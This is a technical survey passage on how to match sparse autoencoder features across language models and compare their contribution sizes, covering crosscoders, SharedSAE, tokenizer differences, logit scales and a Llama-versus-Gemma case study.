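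Decoder directions from two models can't be compared entry by entry, even if the models have the same width, because the individual entries have no fixed meaning. In a model with RMSNorm, we could rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and the outputs would stay the same. Suppose a feature for French text has the decoder direction (1, 0) and the unembedding row for "le" is (2, 0), so their dot product gives a score of 2. After a 90-degree rotation, the direction is (0, 1), the row is (0, 2), and the score is still 2. The original and rotated decoder directions have a cosine of zero, even though they have the same effect on the output.

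*Features of SAEs are universal*, a forum post, compares transformers that have the same architecture and training task but different random initial weights. The rotation between the models was about as far from the identity as a random rotation would be. The post therefore recommends rotating a steering vector before using it in another model.

### Correlated activations on the same text

Activations avoid the problem of coordinates, because each feature has one number per token in either model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two models on the same text and correlated the activations of every feature in one SAE with those of every feature in the other. They paired each feature with its most correlated counterpart, then discarded pairs that:

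- responded mainly to padding, spaces, line breaks or punctuation
- had no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens
- had a correlation below 0.1
- shared a partner with another feature.

Typically about 20 per cent of pairs remained. This method requires both models to split text into the same tokens, so Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer. It also needs enough text for each feature to be active many times. They used 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear only two or three times.

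They then measured how similarly the paired features are arranged in the two models, using two methods that don't depend on coordinates. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) calculates the distance between every two decoder directions within each model and correlates the ranks of these distances across models. The score rises if, for example, "Monday" is closer to "Tuesday" than to "Paris" in both models. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first keeps the directions in which each set of decoder vectors varies most. It then finds weighted sums of the coordinates in one model that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums in the other, and averages these correlations.

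As a control, Lan and colleagues shuffled the pairs and calculated the scores again. For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70 with the matched pairs and 0.009 with the shuffled ones, and RSA was 0.195 and 0.0004, respectively. Middle layers were the most similar, and comparisons involving the first layer were not statistically significant.

Comparing matched pairs with shuffled pairs is essential for small groups of features, where SVCCA can find correlations by chance. In two Pythia models, the matched pairs scored 0.59 for 228 features related to time, compared with 0.05 after shuffling. For 24 features related to emotions, they scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling. Between Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B, 21 features for countries scored 0.39, compared with 0.17 after shuffling, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.07).

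These results are strong evidence that the paired features have related arrangements, but they cover only the pairs that passed the filters. The number that pass depends on the SAEs as well as the models. When Lan and colleagues used their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens compared with billions for the public ones, only 2 to 4 per cent of pairs remained. High correlation also doesn't guarantee a similar arrangement. They found that pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

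Some features' activations may match more because both models were run on the same text than because the models are similar. For example, two features that each detect the word "free" will correlate in almost any pair of models. In work that Lan and colleagues cite, even SAEs trained on a transformer with random weights had interpretable features, and most of these were for single tokens.

### How good can separate matching be?

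*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) reports that most SAE features are similar in transformers and in Mamba models, which process text without attention. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker agreement between individual features in SAEs trained separately on four models with one to two billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B.

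These models have different tokenizers, so the researchers first divided the text into stretches that all four could represent with whole tokens. For example, if one tokenizer keeps "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the stretch is "1989". The researchers then compared the models' activations at the last token of each stretch. About 93 per cent of stretches were a single token in every model.

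Each feature was matched with the feature in the other model that it correlated with most, and several features could share the same match. Requiring a different match for each feature could have lowered the correlations but not raised them.

| What they matched | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Individual entries of the residual stream, different models | 0.14 |
| Features of separate SAEs, different models | 0.45 |
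| Features of separate SAEs, same model but different seeds | 0.77 |

The last row comes from one pair of SAEs for Qwen3. It suggests that randomness in SAE training explains some of the disagreement between models, but probably not most of it.

### Matched activation is not matched contribution

Even a perfect activation match says nothing about which tokens the features promote. Suppose features in two models are both active only on the word "United", always with an activation of 4:

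| | Feature in model A | Feature in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to "States" | 2 | 0 |
| Contribution to "Kingdom" | 0 | 2 |
| Odds of "States" against "Kingdom" | Multiplied by 7.4 | Divided by 7.4 |

The activations have a correlation of 1, and a person reading the text that most activates each feature would give both the same label. But the features have opposite effects on the choice between the two countries. The models could still predict "States" equally often, because other features, later layers or the reconstruction error could offset this difference.

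The correlation can't detect any of this because it takes no account of what the features write.

### Crosscoders

Instead of matching two dictionaries after training, a crosscoder learns one dictionary for both models. Its encoder reads the activations of both and gives each feature a single activation fⱼ, while the decoder has a separate direction for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version. The original design minimises

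‖ε_base‖² + ‖ε_chat‖² + λ Σ fⱼ (‖dⱼ,base‖ + ‖dⱼ,chat‖)

The first two terms are the squared reconstruction errors. The third is an L1 penalty whose strength is λ. Unlike in the SAEs described earlier, the decoder directions don't have length one, and their lengths indicate how much each model uses a feature:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / the larger of the two lengths)

The value is 0.5 when a feature's base and chat directions have equal length, 1 when the base direction has length zero, and 0 when the chat direction has length zero. Researchers who used the method interpreted features with values near 1 as concepts the model learned during chat training.

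Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature has an activation of 1, and a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model. With λ = 1, a decoder direction of length n for a concept of strength a costs

(a − n)² + n

The length that minimizes the loss is a − 0.5, or zero if this is negative. The chat direction therefore has length 0.5 and the base direction has length zero, so Δ is 1. The base model also represents the concept, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

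The second problem is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder can replace a shared feature with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text. A shared feature with an activation of 2 and two directions of length one has a penalty of 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The two replacement features each have a penalty of 2 × 1 = 2, so the total is still 4. The reconstruction is also the same, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only features with a cosine similarity of 1.

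### Finding and preventing false model-specific features

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues take a feature's chat direction and find the multiplier β that makes its contribution fit the base model's activations best:

β_base = the value of β that minimises Σ ‖β f d_chat − h_base‖²

Here h_base is the base model's activation vector and the sum runs over tokens. The same calculation for the chat model gives β_chat. A ratio β_base/β_chat near zero means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means that both models represent it equally. In the shrinkage example, the ratio is 0.4. Fitting the reconstruction and the error separately shows which of the two problems occurred.

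An L1 crosscoder trained on layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B and its chat version had 3,176 features that appeared to be chat-only, but most failed this test. A BatchTopK crosscoder trained on the same layer largely avoided both problems, because it has no penalty on decoder lengths and because representing one concept with two features uses two of the limited number that can be active.

Minder and colleagues also tested whether the chat-specific features affect predictions. They added the features' chat contributions to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. Over the first nine tokens measured in each response, the half of the BatchTopK features with the largest Δ reduced the divergence by 50 per cent, and the other half by 6 per cent. With L1, the features with the largest Δ did no better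 than the rest.

Using all the features reduced the divergence by 78 per cent over those nine tokens but only 59 per cent over full responses, where using the chat model's reconstruction error instead reduced it slightly more. A crosscoder can therefore miss much of the difference between two models even when its chat-specific features are genuine. It also can't distinguish a concept that is new to the chat model from an old one that is now active on different text.

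### SharedSAE

An ordinary crosscoder needs the activations of every model to encode a text. SharedSAE, which Ognev and colleagues published in September 2026, can encode a text from one model alone. Its dictionary has 32,768 features, of which 128 are active at each token, and each model has its own encoder and decoder. If aₘ is the vector of feature activations from model m's encoder, SharedSAE chooses the active features by

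TopK(Σ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖)

Dividing by the length gives each model equal influence over which features are selected. Without this step, Gemma had 93 per cent of the influence because its activations are much larger. The selected activations keep their original sizes. In half of the steps, training uses one randomly chosen model to select the features for all four, which prepares each encoder to work alone.

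The loss contains each model's reconstruction error when it uses its own activations, plus the error when another model's decoder uses those activations after rescaling. The second term encourages a feature number, such as 500, to represent the same thing in all four models.

With features selected separately for each model, SharedSAE explained 80.3 per cent of the variance on average, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate SAEs. The median correlation between a feature's activations in two models was 0.79, slightly above the 0.77 for two separate SAEs of Qwen3. Of the 128 features selected for each model on the same token, about 59 were common to all four models.

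Training directly encourages some of this agreement, so the correlations alone are weak evidence that the models already shared these features. However, agreement remained high (0.72) on Wikipedia articles, which weren't in the training data. In an earlier version, removing the part of the loss that reconstructs one model from another lowered the correlation only from 0.87 to 0.70.

A feature can also seem specific to one model because the token sample is too small. Using 20,000 tokens, Ognev and colleagues first classified 1,397 features as specific. With 100,000 tokens, only 305 kept that label, and most of the others turned out to be shared or too rare to classify.

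### Do shared features have shared output effects?

Output effects provide a more independent test of a match because the training loss doesn't compare them. Ognev and colleagues selected 280 features, mostly ones that several models used and whose activations were well correlated. They added each feature's decoder direction to the residual stream at four times a typical strong activation, then compared the 30 tokens whose logits rose most in each model. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. Under the logit lens, the median overlap was 0.27.

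These figures understate the agreement in meaning. For example, one feature for geological layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma but Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen. Even allowing for this, the features' labels agreed much more than the tokens they promoted. The researchers labelled 90 of these features separately for each model, based on the text that activated the feature most in that model. For 88 of the features, all four labels described the same concept.

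They also calculated the input and output scores that Arad and colleagues use to select features for steering. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for input scores and 0.48 for output scores. How strongly a shared feature affects output in one model therefore only moderately predicts how strongly it does so in another.

In a smaller test, steering with 12 shared features, each added at its usual strong activation, made the intended concept appear in 16 to 22 percentage points more of the continuations, depending on the model. Random features changed this share by at most four points. Features for broad topics, such as geology, usually worked in several models, but features that detect particular tokens, such as the names of months, did not work in any model at any strength. A feature that is easy to match by its input can therefore still be a poor choice for comparing outputs.

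### Reusing one autoencoder after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so the fine-tuned model largely keeps the base model's coordinates. The simplest approach is to apply the base model's SAE to both models, so that each feature is matched with itself. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* (Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea, 2024) tests this by measuring the variance explained, the number of active features, and the prediction loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. Base SAEs worked much worse on a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, but their results on a fine-tuned Mistral-7B stayed within a reasonable range.

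An SAE trained on a base model may not transfer well to a fine-tuned version, although the two models tend to have similar features. When Lan and colleagues compared separate SAEs for Gemma-1-2B and its instruction-tuned version, about half of the feature pairs passed their filters, and SVCCA, a measure of similarity, was 0.84. If a base SAE transfers poorly, training a new encoder and decoder can help. Ognev and colleagues did this for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct while keeping SharedSAE's features fixed, and the resulting SAE explained as much variance as one trained only for that model.

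Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version through the same SAE requires good reconstruction in both, but good reconstruction doesn't show that a feature contributes equally in both. The decoder directions are identical, so a difference in a feature's direct contribution must come from its activation, the final normalisation or the unembedding. Its total effect can also differ because fine-tuning changes the later layers. If the fine-tuned model has learned a concept that the base SAE lacks, that concept's contribution will be counted in the reconstruction error or under features with other meanings.

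### Similar written explanations

Features can be matched by their automatic descriptions, without running both models on the same text. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* turned a language model's description of each single-token feature into a vector that represents the description's meaning. For 24 per cent of these features in GPT-2, the vector had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the vector for a feature in Gemma.

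This test assumes that the descriptions are accurate and specific. In an example from SharedSAE, labels based on Qwen, OLMo and Llama described one shared feature as responding to possessives, while the label based on Gemma was "word-initial uppercase fragment". That Gemma label also described two other features in the dictionary. Matching by description could therefore miss the first feature's counterpart and pair it with an unrelated feature.

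Single-token features should be among the easiest to match this way, because a good description can name the token. But the 24 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing how many unrelated features would also pass, and the chance of a false match grows with the number of candidates. Descriptions based on activating text also have the same weakness as activation correlations, because the label "United" would fit both features in the earlier example.

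### Matching by output effect

To compare contributions, researchers could pair features that change the logits in similar ways. Rotating the residual stream doesn't affect these changes. For direct effects, they could calculate each feature's score for every token the two vocabularies share, subtract the average score, and correlate the results across models. For total effects, they could ablate or amplify the features in the same texts and correlate the logit changes.

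A related approach starts with the logit changes that a feature causes in one model and looks for a vector in the other model that would cause the same changes. For direct effects with a fixed divisor, this vector can be found by linear regression on the second model's unembedding. A good fit shows that adding the vector could produce similar logit changes in the second model, but not that the model has a feature in that direction or ever uses it.

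Features that respond to different constructions can also have similar output effects. One feature might promote "s" after "let" and an apostrophe, and another might promote it after a person's name and an apostrophe. Their token scores could be almost identical.

Existing studies mostly use output similarity to check a comparison rather than to find matching features. Kutsyk and colleagues compared features by both their activations and their effects on the logits, and the results were mostly consistent with how well the SAE transferred. Ognev and colleagues tested the output effects of features that SharedSAE had already matched.

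If a researcher pairs features because they have similar output effects, it is circular to then report that similarity as a finding. Suppose the output correlations between unrelated features vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. The best of 32,768 candidates would then have a correlation of about 0.4 by chance. Testing the pairs on new text removes some of this chance similarity, but the method would still have excluded every pair of features that activate on similar inputs but have different output effects.

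It is better to pair features by their activations and then measure their output effects, using shuffled pairs as a control. If features are paired by output effects instead, their activations can serve as the independent check.

### Comparing predictions without matching features

Sometimes the question is only where two models predict differently, and no feature matching is necessary. Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, train an SAE on descriptions of text instead of on either model's activations. For each word in a collection, they combine:

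- 768 numbers from a separate language model, Longformer, that represent the word in its context
- the probability that the first model assigns to the word
- the probability that the second model assigns to it.

If a model splits a word into several tokens, the word's probability is the product of the token probabilities, so the two models can have different tokenizers. The two models' probabilities for the word are scaled up until they account for 70 per cent of the size of the SAE's input, because the SAE might otherwise fail to represent them. The SAE has 3,000 features, each of which represents a kind of word in context.

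Tjuatja and Neubig examine up to 50 of the words that activate each feature most strongly. They keep the feature if the median difference between the models' probabilities is above 0.1 or the median difference in log probability is above 1. The second criterion can detect differences for rare words, because probabilities of 0.001 and 0.003 differ by only 0.002 but their logarithms differ by 1.1. A language model then describes each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard poor descriptions.

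In a comparison of Llama 2 and OLMo 2 models on about 80 million words, larger models were better at predicting archaic spelling and vernacular, while chat models were better at some kinds of dialogue. Models with almost the same average performance, such as Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B (perplexities per word of 9.86 and 9.80), also differed, for example in how well they predicted certain formatting and sentence structures.

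Tjuatja and Neubig give the SAE the probabilities during training and choose features with large differences on the words used to train it, so some of the differences could be smaller in new text. BehaviorBox also doesn't show what inside the models causes the differences. To find out, a researcher could take one of these groups of words and use attribution or ablation on each model separately to measure which features affect its predictions. This would compare how the two models handle the same kind of text without assuming that any feature in one model has a counterpart in the other.

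## How can contribution sizes be compared between two language models?

Suppose two models each have a feature for French text, and the two features are active on the same passages. Removing the feature lowers the logit of "le" by 2 in model A and by 1 in model B. The feature may matter twice as much in model A, but the ratio could also come from a difference in units. Some scales inside a model and its SAE are arbitrary, so only quantities that stay the same when those scales change can be meaningfully compared.

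### What each measure depends on

An activation of 8 in one SAE isn't necessarily a larger contribution than an activation of 4 in another, because activations depend on the length of the decoder direction. The vector the feature adds doesn't have this problem, but its length depends on the size of the model's residual stream, which is much larger in some models than in others. A feature's direct contribution to a logit already accounts for this difference, because the final normalisation divides by the size of the stream.

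A feature's contribution to a single logit includes an arbitrary constant. Adding the same vector to every row of the unembedding matrix changes the contribution but, in a model without a softcap, not the probabilities. Two models could therefore make identical predictions on every text and still differ in how much the French feature adds to "le". This constant cancels in the feature's contribution to the difference between two logits.

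| Quantity | No longer depends on | Still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | – | The length of the decoder direction |
| Length of the vector the feature adds | The length of the decoder direction | The size of the residual stream |
| Contribution to one logit | The size of the residual stream | A constant shared by all tokens |
| Contribution to a logit difference | The shared constant | The choice of tokens and the model's overall logit scale |
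| Change in probability | The shared constant | The probability without the feature |

Subtracting the average logit also removes the shared constant, but the average covers a different set of tokens in each model. Averaging only over tokens that both vocabularies contain avoids this.

The length of an SAE's decoder directions can't by itself explain a difference in contribution size, because the activations would compensate for it. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* compares two JumpReLU SAEs for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B. Removing a feature worsened its token's rank much less with GemmaScope than with a community SAE (a median of 0.51 compared with 2.06 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). Cho and colleagues consider this consistent with GemmaScope's decoder directions being constrained to length one. For that constraint to explain the difference, it would have to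 make training find different features.

Measures that are free of arbitrary units can still disagree about which model has the larger effect. Suppose a feature raises the log odds of one answer against another by 1 in model A and by 2 in model B. Model A starts at a probability of 0.50 and model B at 0.95:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log odds | 1 | 2 |
| Probability without the feature | 0.50 | 0.95 |
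| Probability with the feature | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| Change in probability | 0.23 | 0.04 |

The feature shifts the odds more in model B, but it changes the output more often in model A. To remove the effect of the models' different starting probabilities, a researcher can convert each change in log odds into the probability change it would produce from a starting probability of 0.5. This change would be 0.23 for model A and 0.38 for model B.

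### Comparing words instead of tokens

Comparing a logit difference across two models requires two tokens that exist in both. A token with the same spelling can still represent different continuations in each model. Suppose model A has a single token for "Maryland", while model B splits it into "Mary" and "land". In model B, the probability of "Mary" includes every continuation that begins with "Maryland". A feature that promotes the state would therefore raise the probability of "Mary" in model B but not in model A.

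Comparing the probabilities of complete words avoids this. A word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, as in Tjuatja and Neubig's BehaviorBox comparisons. If model B gives "Mary" a probability of 0.5 and "land" a probability of 0.6 after "Mary", it gives "Maryland" a probability of 0.3. The remaining 0.2 is the probability of "Mary" followed by something else.

Many words also have several versions, with or without a leading space or a capital letter. Here the probabilities have to be added, not multiplied. Suppose a feature changes a model's predictions as follows:

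| | " Paris" | "Paris" | " London" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the feature | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| With the feature | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The log odds of Paris against London rise by 0.69 if we count only the versions with a leading space, but by 0.51 if we count both versions of "Paris", because part of the change was probability moving from one version of "Paris" to the other. A second model might have put nearly all the probability on one version from the start, so leaving out the others would make the two models look more different than they are.

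For any two answers A and B, each of which can be a set of strings, the feature's effect is

effect = log(P(A) / P(B)) with the feature − log(P(A) / P(B)) without it

For two single tokens in a model without a softcap, this equals the change in their logit difference. For longer strings, it no longer splits exactly into one term per feature, because each additional token has its own softmax. It is still well defined for an ablation, as long as the feature is removed at comparable positions in both models. Model B processes "Mary" before it predicts "land", so a feature could be active at a position that model A doesn't have. Removing features only in the prompt keeps the interventions comparable.

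### Probability distributions over different tokenizers

KL divergence covers every possible next token, so it is harder to compare between models with different vocabularies. A larger vocabulary can divide the same text into more alternatives, so a feature can shift probability among more of them. Merging alternatives can lower the KL divergence but never raise it.

The simplest solution is to choose a list of words, calculate their probabilities in both models, and put everything else in one category. The categories have to be mutually exclusive, so "Mary" shouldn't include "Maryland". This gives a divergence for each model over the same outcomes, but misses changes within the "everything else" category.

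A more complete approach converts both models to distributions over characters or bytes. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) gives exact and approximate algorithms for this. On four public models, the approximation was accurate even with little computation. *Transducing Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to other units, including words. Such algorithms are useful partly because a model can spread a string's probability over several ways of splitting it into tokens, as *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out. Multiplying the token probabilities along the standard split therefore gives a lower bound on the string's probability.

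*Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) calculates the probability of the first byte exactly, by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that start with it, and approximates the probabilities of later bytes. But the first byte of an English word's token is often a space, so comparing first bytes can miss a shift from one word to another. Suppose a feature raises the probability of " Paris" from 0.4 to 0.6 and lowers that of " London" from 0.4 to 0.2. If the other tokens stay the same, the KL divergence is 0.105 over tokens but zero over first bytes. Moving the space into the prompt may not help, because a trailing space can strongly affect how a token-based model processes the prompt, as Vieira and colleagues note.

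Another method converts one model's predictions to the other's tokens. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) defines the converted probability of a token sequence as the chance that text from the first model starts with that sequence after the second tokenizer splits the text. Simply looking up the matching token can fail. In the paper's example, Llama 3 never predicts "2" as the next token after "111+11=12", because its tokenizer has a single token for "122" and so "12" followed by "2" doesn't occur in the tokenized text.

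The conversion works for tokenizers based on byte-pair encoding, which builds long tokens by repeatedly merging shorter ones. If one vocabulary contains only the earlier merges of the other, the conversion is exact and needs a fixed number of model runs per token. For unrelated vocabularies, exact conversion takes a lot of computation, so Phan and colleagues also provide a faster approximation. They developed the method to train small models to imitate larger ones and didn't use it to compare features. To compare features, a researcher would convert a model's predictions with the feature present and again with it removed, then calculate the KL divergence between the two converted predictions.

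### Effects on the loss

Tokenizers also affect comparisons of average loss. Suppose removing a feature raises the total loss on a 1,000-byte passage by 2 nats in both models. If model A splits the passage into 200 tokens and model B into 250, the increase per token is 0.010 nats in model A and 0.008 nats in model B. The increase per byte is 0.002 nats in both.

Bytes don't make the loss itself independent of the tokenizer, however. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, consider models that have learned nothing and give every token the same probability. Their loss per byte is

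loss per byte = tokens per byte × log(vocabulary size)

A larger vocabulary splits text into fewer tokens but makes each one harder to guess. On English web text, loss was lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens, even though all the models were equally useless. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no measure can meet all three of these conditions: give the best score only to the true distribution, give identical predictions identical scores, and treat all untrained models as equal.

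Tokenizer differences are less of a problem when comparing a model's loss with and without a feature, because any constant advantage from the tokenizer cancels. But how much the loss changes could still depend on the tokenizer.

Schaeffer and Koyejo also give a reason to prefer log odds between answers. They divide the loss on a correct multiple-choice answer into three parts: giving one of the listed answers at all, choosing the right one, and spelling it out. In 49 released models, a change of tokenizer mostly affected the first part. This part cancels when we compare two answers in the same context, so their log odds should depend less on the tokenizer than the loss does. The log odds still depend on it somewhat, since an untrained model, for example, favours the answer with the fewest tokens.

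### Confidence, temperature and softcaps

Suppose model B is a copy of model A with every logit doubled. Both models rank all tokens in the same order, but every feature contributes twice as much to a logit difference in model B. This difference is real when measuring how far a feature shifts the odds as the model generates text, but misleading when judging how large the feature's role is compared with the model's other features.

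Temperature describes this kind of difference. Dividing all logits by a temperature T before the softmax makes the model less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if it is below 1. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so tokens it gives a probability of 0.7 should be correct 70 per cent of the time. One way to adjust for overconfidence is to find the T that gives each model the lowest loss on the same text, then divide its contributions by that T. Model B's best T would be twice model A's, so their contributions would become equal.

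This correction should accompany the original figures because the adjusted contributions no longer describe how the model normally behaves. The correction also applies one factor to the whole model, so it can't fix both errors if the model is overconfident about dates but underconfident about names.

Another option is to divide a contribution by the logit difference it helps produce. If a feature contributes 0.5 to a difference of 2 in model A and 1 to a difference of 4 in model B, its share is 25 per cent in both. But shares become unstable when the difference is small, and can be negative or exceed 100 per cent because other terms can have the opposite sign. A related problem arose when He and colleagues combined reconstruction errors from six models with different logit scales. They reported the errors both in logits and relative to the original score.

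Models can also start from different probabilities on the same text. On the collection that Tjuatja and Neubig used, Llama 2 7B had a per-word perplexity of 9.9, and its chat version had 13.9. Reporting the starting probabilities makes such differences visible.

A softcap compresses large logits more than small ones, so it changes the scale differently for each token. If either model has a softcap, effects on predictions should be compared after the cap is applied, and direct contributions before it is applied.

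### Layers, autoencoders and texts

Layer 20 is near the middle of a 42-layer model but more than 60 per cent of the way through a 32-layer model. Comparing layers at the same relative depth accounts for this, but the number of layers remaining still differs. That number could matter more than relative depth if the feature acts mainly through later layers, or if those layers cancel part of its effect. Matching layers by either measure doesn't guarantee that they have the same function, so it is safer to measure the effect at every layer and compare all the results than to choose a single pair.

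A feature's measured contribution depends partly on how much of the activation the SAE captures. If two models represent French equally strongly, but one SAE captures all of this signal and the other leaves 30 per cent of it in its reconstruction error, the French feature's measured contribution will be 30 per cent smaller in the second model. Two SAEs with the same overall error could still differ in how well they capture French, so the error term's contribution to the chosen logit difference is more informative than the variance explained.

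A twofold difference in average effect between two language models could also come entirely from a difference in the sparsity of their SAEs. In Cho and colleagues' TopK SAEs, varying the sparsity changed the average effect about fourfold.

The average effect over a text also depends on how often the feature is active:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text where the feature is active | 2% | 0.5% |
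| Average effect where it is active | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average effect over all text | 0.010 | 0.005 |

The feature is stronger in model B when it is active, but its total effect is twice as large in model A. This comparison requires running both models on the same text, and a length limit measured in tokens can prevent that. Cho and colleagues used sequences of 128 tokens and tokenized the raw text separately for each model. A sequence of that length covers more text when a model's tokens are longer. Cutting each text at the same character for both models avoids this problem.

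### An example with Llama and Gemma

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng removed features that promote a coherent set of tokens and measured the absolute change in the logit of each feature's top token. At layer 20, the median change was 2.75 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B (2.253) as in Gemma-2-9B (0.818).

Of the tested Gemma layers, layer 25 is the closest in relative depth to layer 20 of Llama (60 per cent in Gemma and 63 per cent in Llama). Its median was 1.227, which lowers the ratio to 1.84. Layer 30 of Gemma and layer 20 of Llama each have 11 layers after them. The median for layer 30 was 2.133, which lowers the ratio further, to 1.06.

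Each model's contribution size can be divided by the effect of removing Liu and Deng's comparison features, which lack a coherent token list. This would cancel a difference in the models' overall logit scales, because a larger scale would increase both measurements by the same factor. The result is about 29 at layer 20 of Llama (2.253 / 0.0781) and about 26 at layer 25 of Gemma (1.227 / 0.0469), a ratio of 1.10.

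The table gives the result for Llama's layer 20 divided by the result for each Gemma layer, both for the logit of the top token and for the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary:

| Gemma layer | What it matches | Logit change | Logit change, relative to controls | KL divergence | KL divergence, relative to controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Layer number | 2.75 | 1.38 | 8.0 | 0.47 |
| 25 | Relative depth | 1.84 | 1.10 | 3.5 | 0.31 |
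| 30 | Layers remaining | 1.06 | 0.63 | 1.8 | 0.16 |

The effect in Llama ranges from about a sixth to eight times the effect in Gemma, depending on the measure. The logit change measures the size of a feature's effect, while the figure relative to controls measures how large that effect is compared with those of other features in the same model. Llama's features had larger effects in the middle layers, but so did its control features.

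The figures relative to controls are also fragile because they divide by very small numbers. Allowing for rounding, all eight of Gemma's median control effects on the logit are whole multiples of 1/128. Liu and Deng don't discuss this pattern, but it would be expected if the model calculated its logits at low precision. It suggests that the control effects are close to the smallest change the calculation could represent. At layer 25, the median is 6/128. If it were one step lower, the ratio between the models would fall from 1.10 to 0.92, reversing which model appears to have the larger effect. If it were one step higher, the ratio would rise to 1.29.

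Rounding is an even greater problem for the KL divergence. The reported control value for layer 25 is 0.0003, which could be rounded from anything between 0.00025 and 0.00035, so the ratio of 0.31 could be anywhere from about 0.26 to 0.36. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the median control effect in Gemma-2-9B was zero to five decimal places, which makes division impossible.

Subtracting the control effect is more stable. It leaves 2.175 logits for Llama and 1.180 for Gemma at layer 25, still a ratio of 1.84. But subtraction doesn't correct for a difference in logit scale. Reporting the feature and control effects separately lets readers see what either adjustment does.

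The comparison also changes with depth. With one layer remaining in each model, the median logit change was 4.643 in Llama and 7.129 in Gemma, so Gemma had the larger effect. Cho and colleagues found a similar reversal with single-token features on ordinary web text:

| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Average logit change at layer 20 of Llama and layer 25 of Gemma | −0.710 | −0.416 |
| Average logit change with one layer remaining | −0.108 | −0.403 |

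The agreement is some evidence that the reversal isn't specific to one choice of features or text. But the late result for Llama comes from only 13 features. Both studies also used GemmaScope for Gemma and LlamaScope for Llama, so the reversal could come from a difference between the SAE families rather than between the language models.

Several other differences remain in Liu and Deng's data:

- **Features.** The study did not match features across models, and it used different thresholds for a coherent token list in each.
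- **Tokens and texts.** Each feature has its own target token and text, which differ between the models in meaning, difficulty and starting probability.
- **Dictionary size.** Llama's SAEs have 32,768 features per layer and Gemma's have 16,384.
- **Missing controls.** At layer 20 of Llama, only 79 of the 100 features had a suitable comparison feature, compared with 97 at layer 25 of Gemma.
- **Logit measure.** The change in one logit includes any change common to all tokens. Gemma 2 also has a softcap, and Liu and Deng don't state whether they measured logits before or after it. If it was after, a change of 1.227 near an original logit of 20 would correspond to nearly 1.9 before the cap.

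These results can't establish that a feature of a given kind contributes more in one model than in the other. They are better evidence about how effects change with depth within each model, where the SAE family, tokenizer and logit scale stay the same.

### A procedure for comparing two models

The following procedure is a synthesis of these points, not an established standard:

1. **Pair the features.** Match them by their activations on one set of texts, and measure their effects on different texts. Use shuffled pairs to find out how much similarity arises by chance.
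2. **Use the same strings.** Give both models identical texts, cut at the same character, and predict the same words. Prefer words that are single tokens in both models. Add up versions that differ only in spaces or capital letters.
3. **Choose the layers in advance.** Compare full depth profiles if possible. Otherwise, report one comparison by relative depth and one by the number of remaining layers.
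4. **Make the same intervention.** Set the feature to zero at corresponding positions, keep the reconstruction error, and run the later layers again. Record how often and how strongly the feature is active.
5. **Report more than one output measure.** Give the change in log odds between two chosen answers and the KL divergence over the same outcomes in both models. Include the starting probabilities, and repeat the log odds with each model's fitted temperature.
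6. **Measure matched controls.** Choose features that are active at the same positions and add a vector of similar length relative to the residual stream. Report their effects separately, and divide by them only if they are clearly above zero.
7. **Use several SAEs for each model.** Vary the random seed, width and sparsity, and train SAEs with the same recipe on both models if possible. Report how much of the chosen logit difference falls under the reconstruction error.
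8. **Calculate intervals that include all of this variation.** Resample the SAEs, the feature pairs and the texts, not just the tokens. Keep related texts together, as He and colleagues do with rewordings of the same test case.

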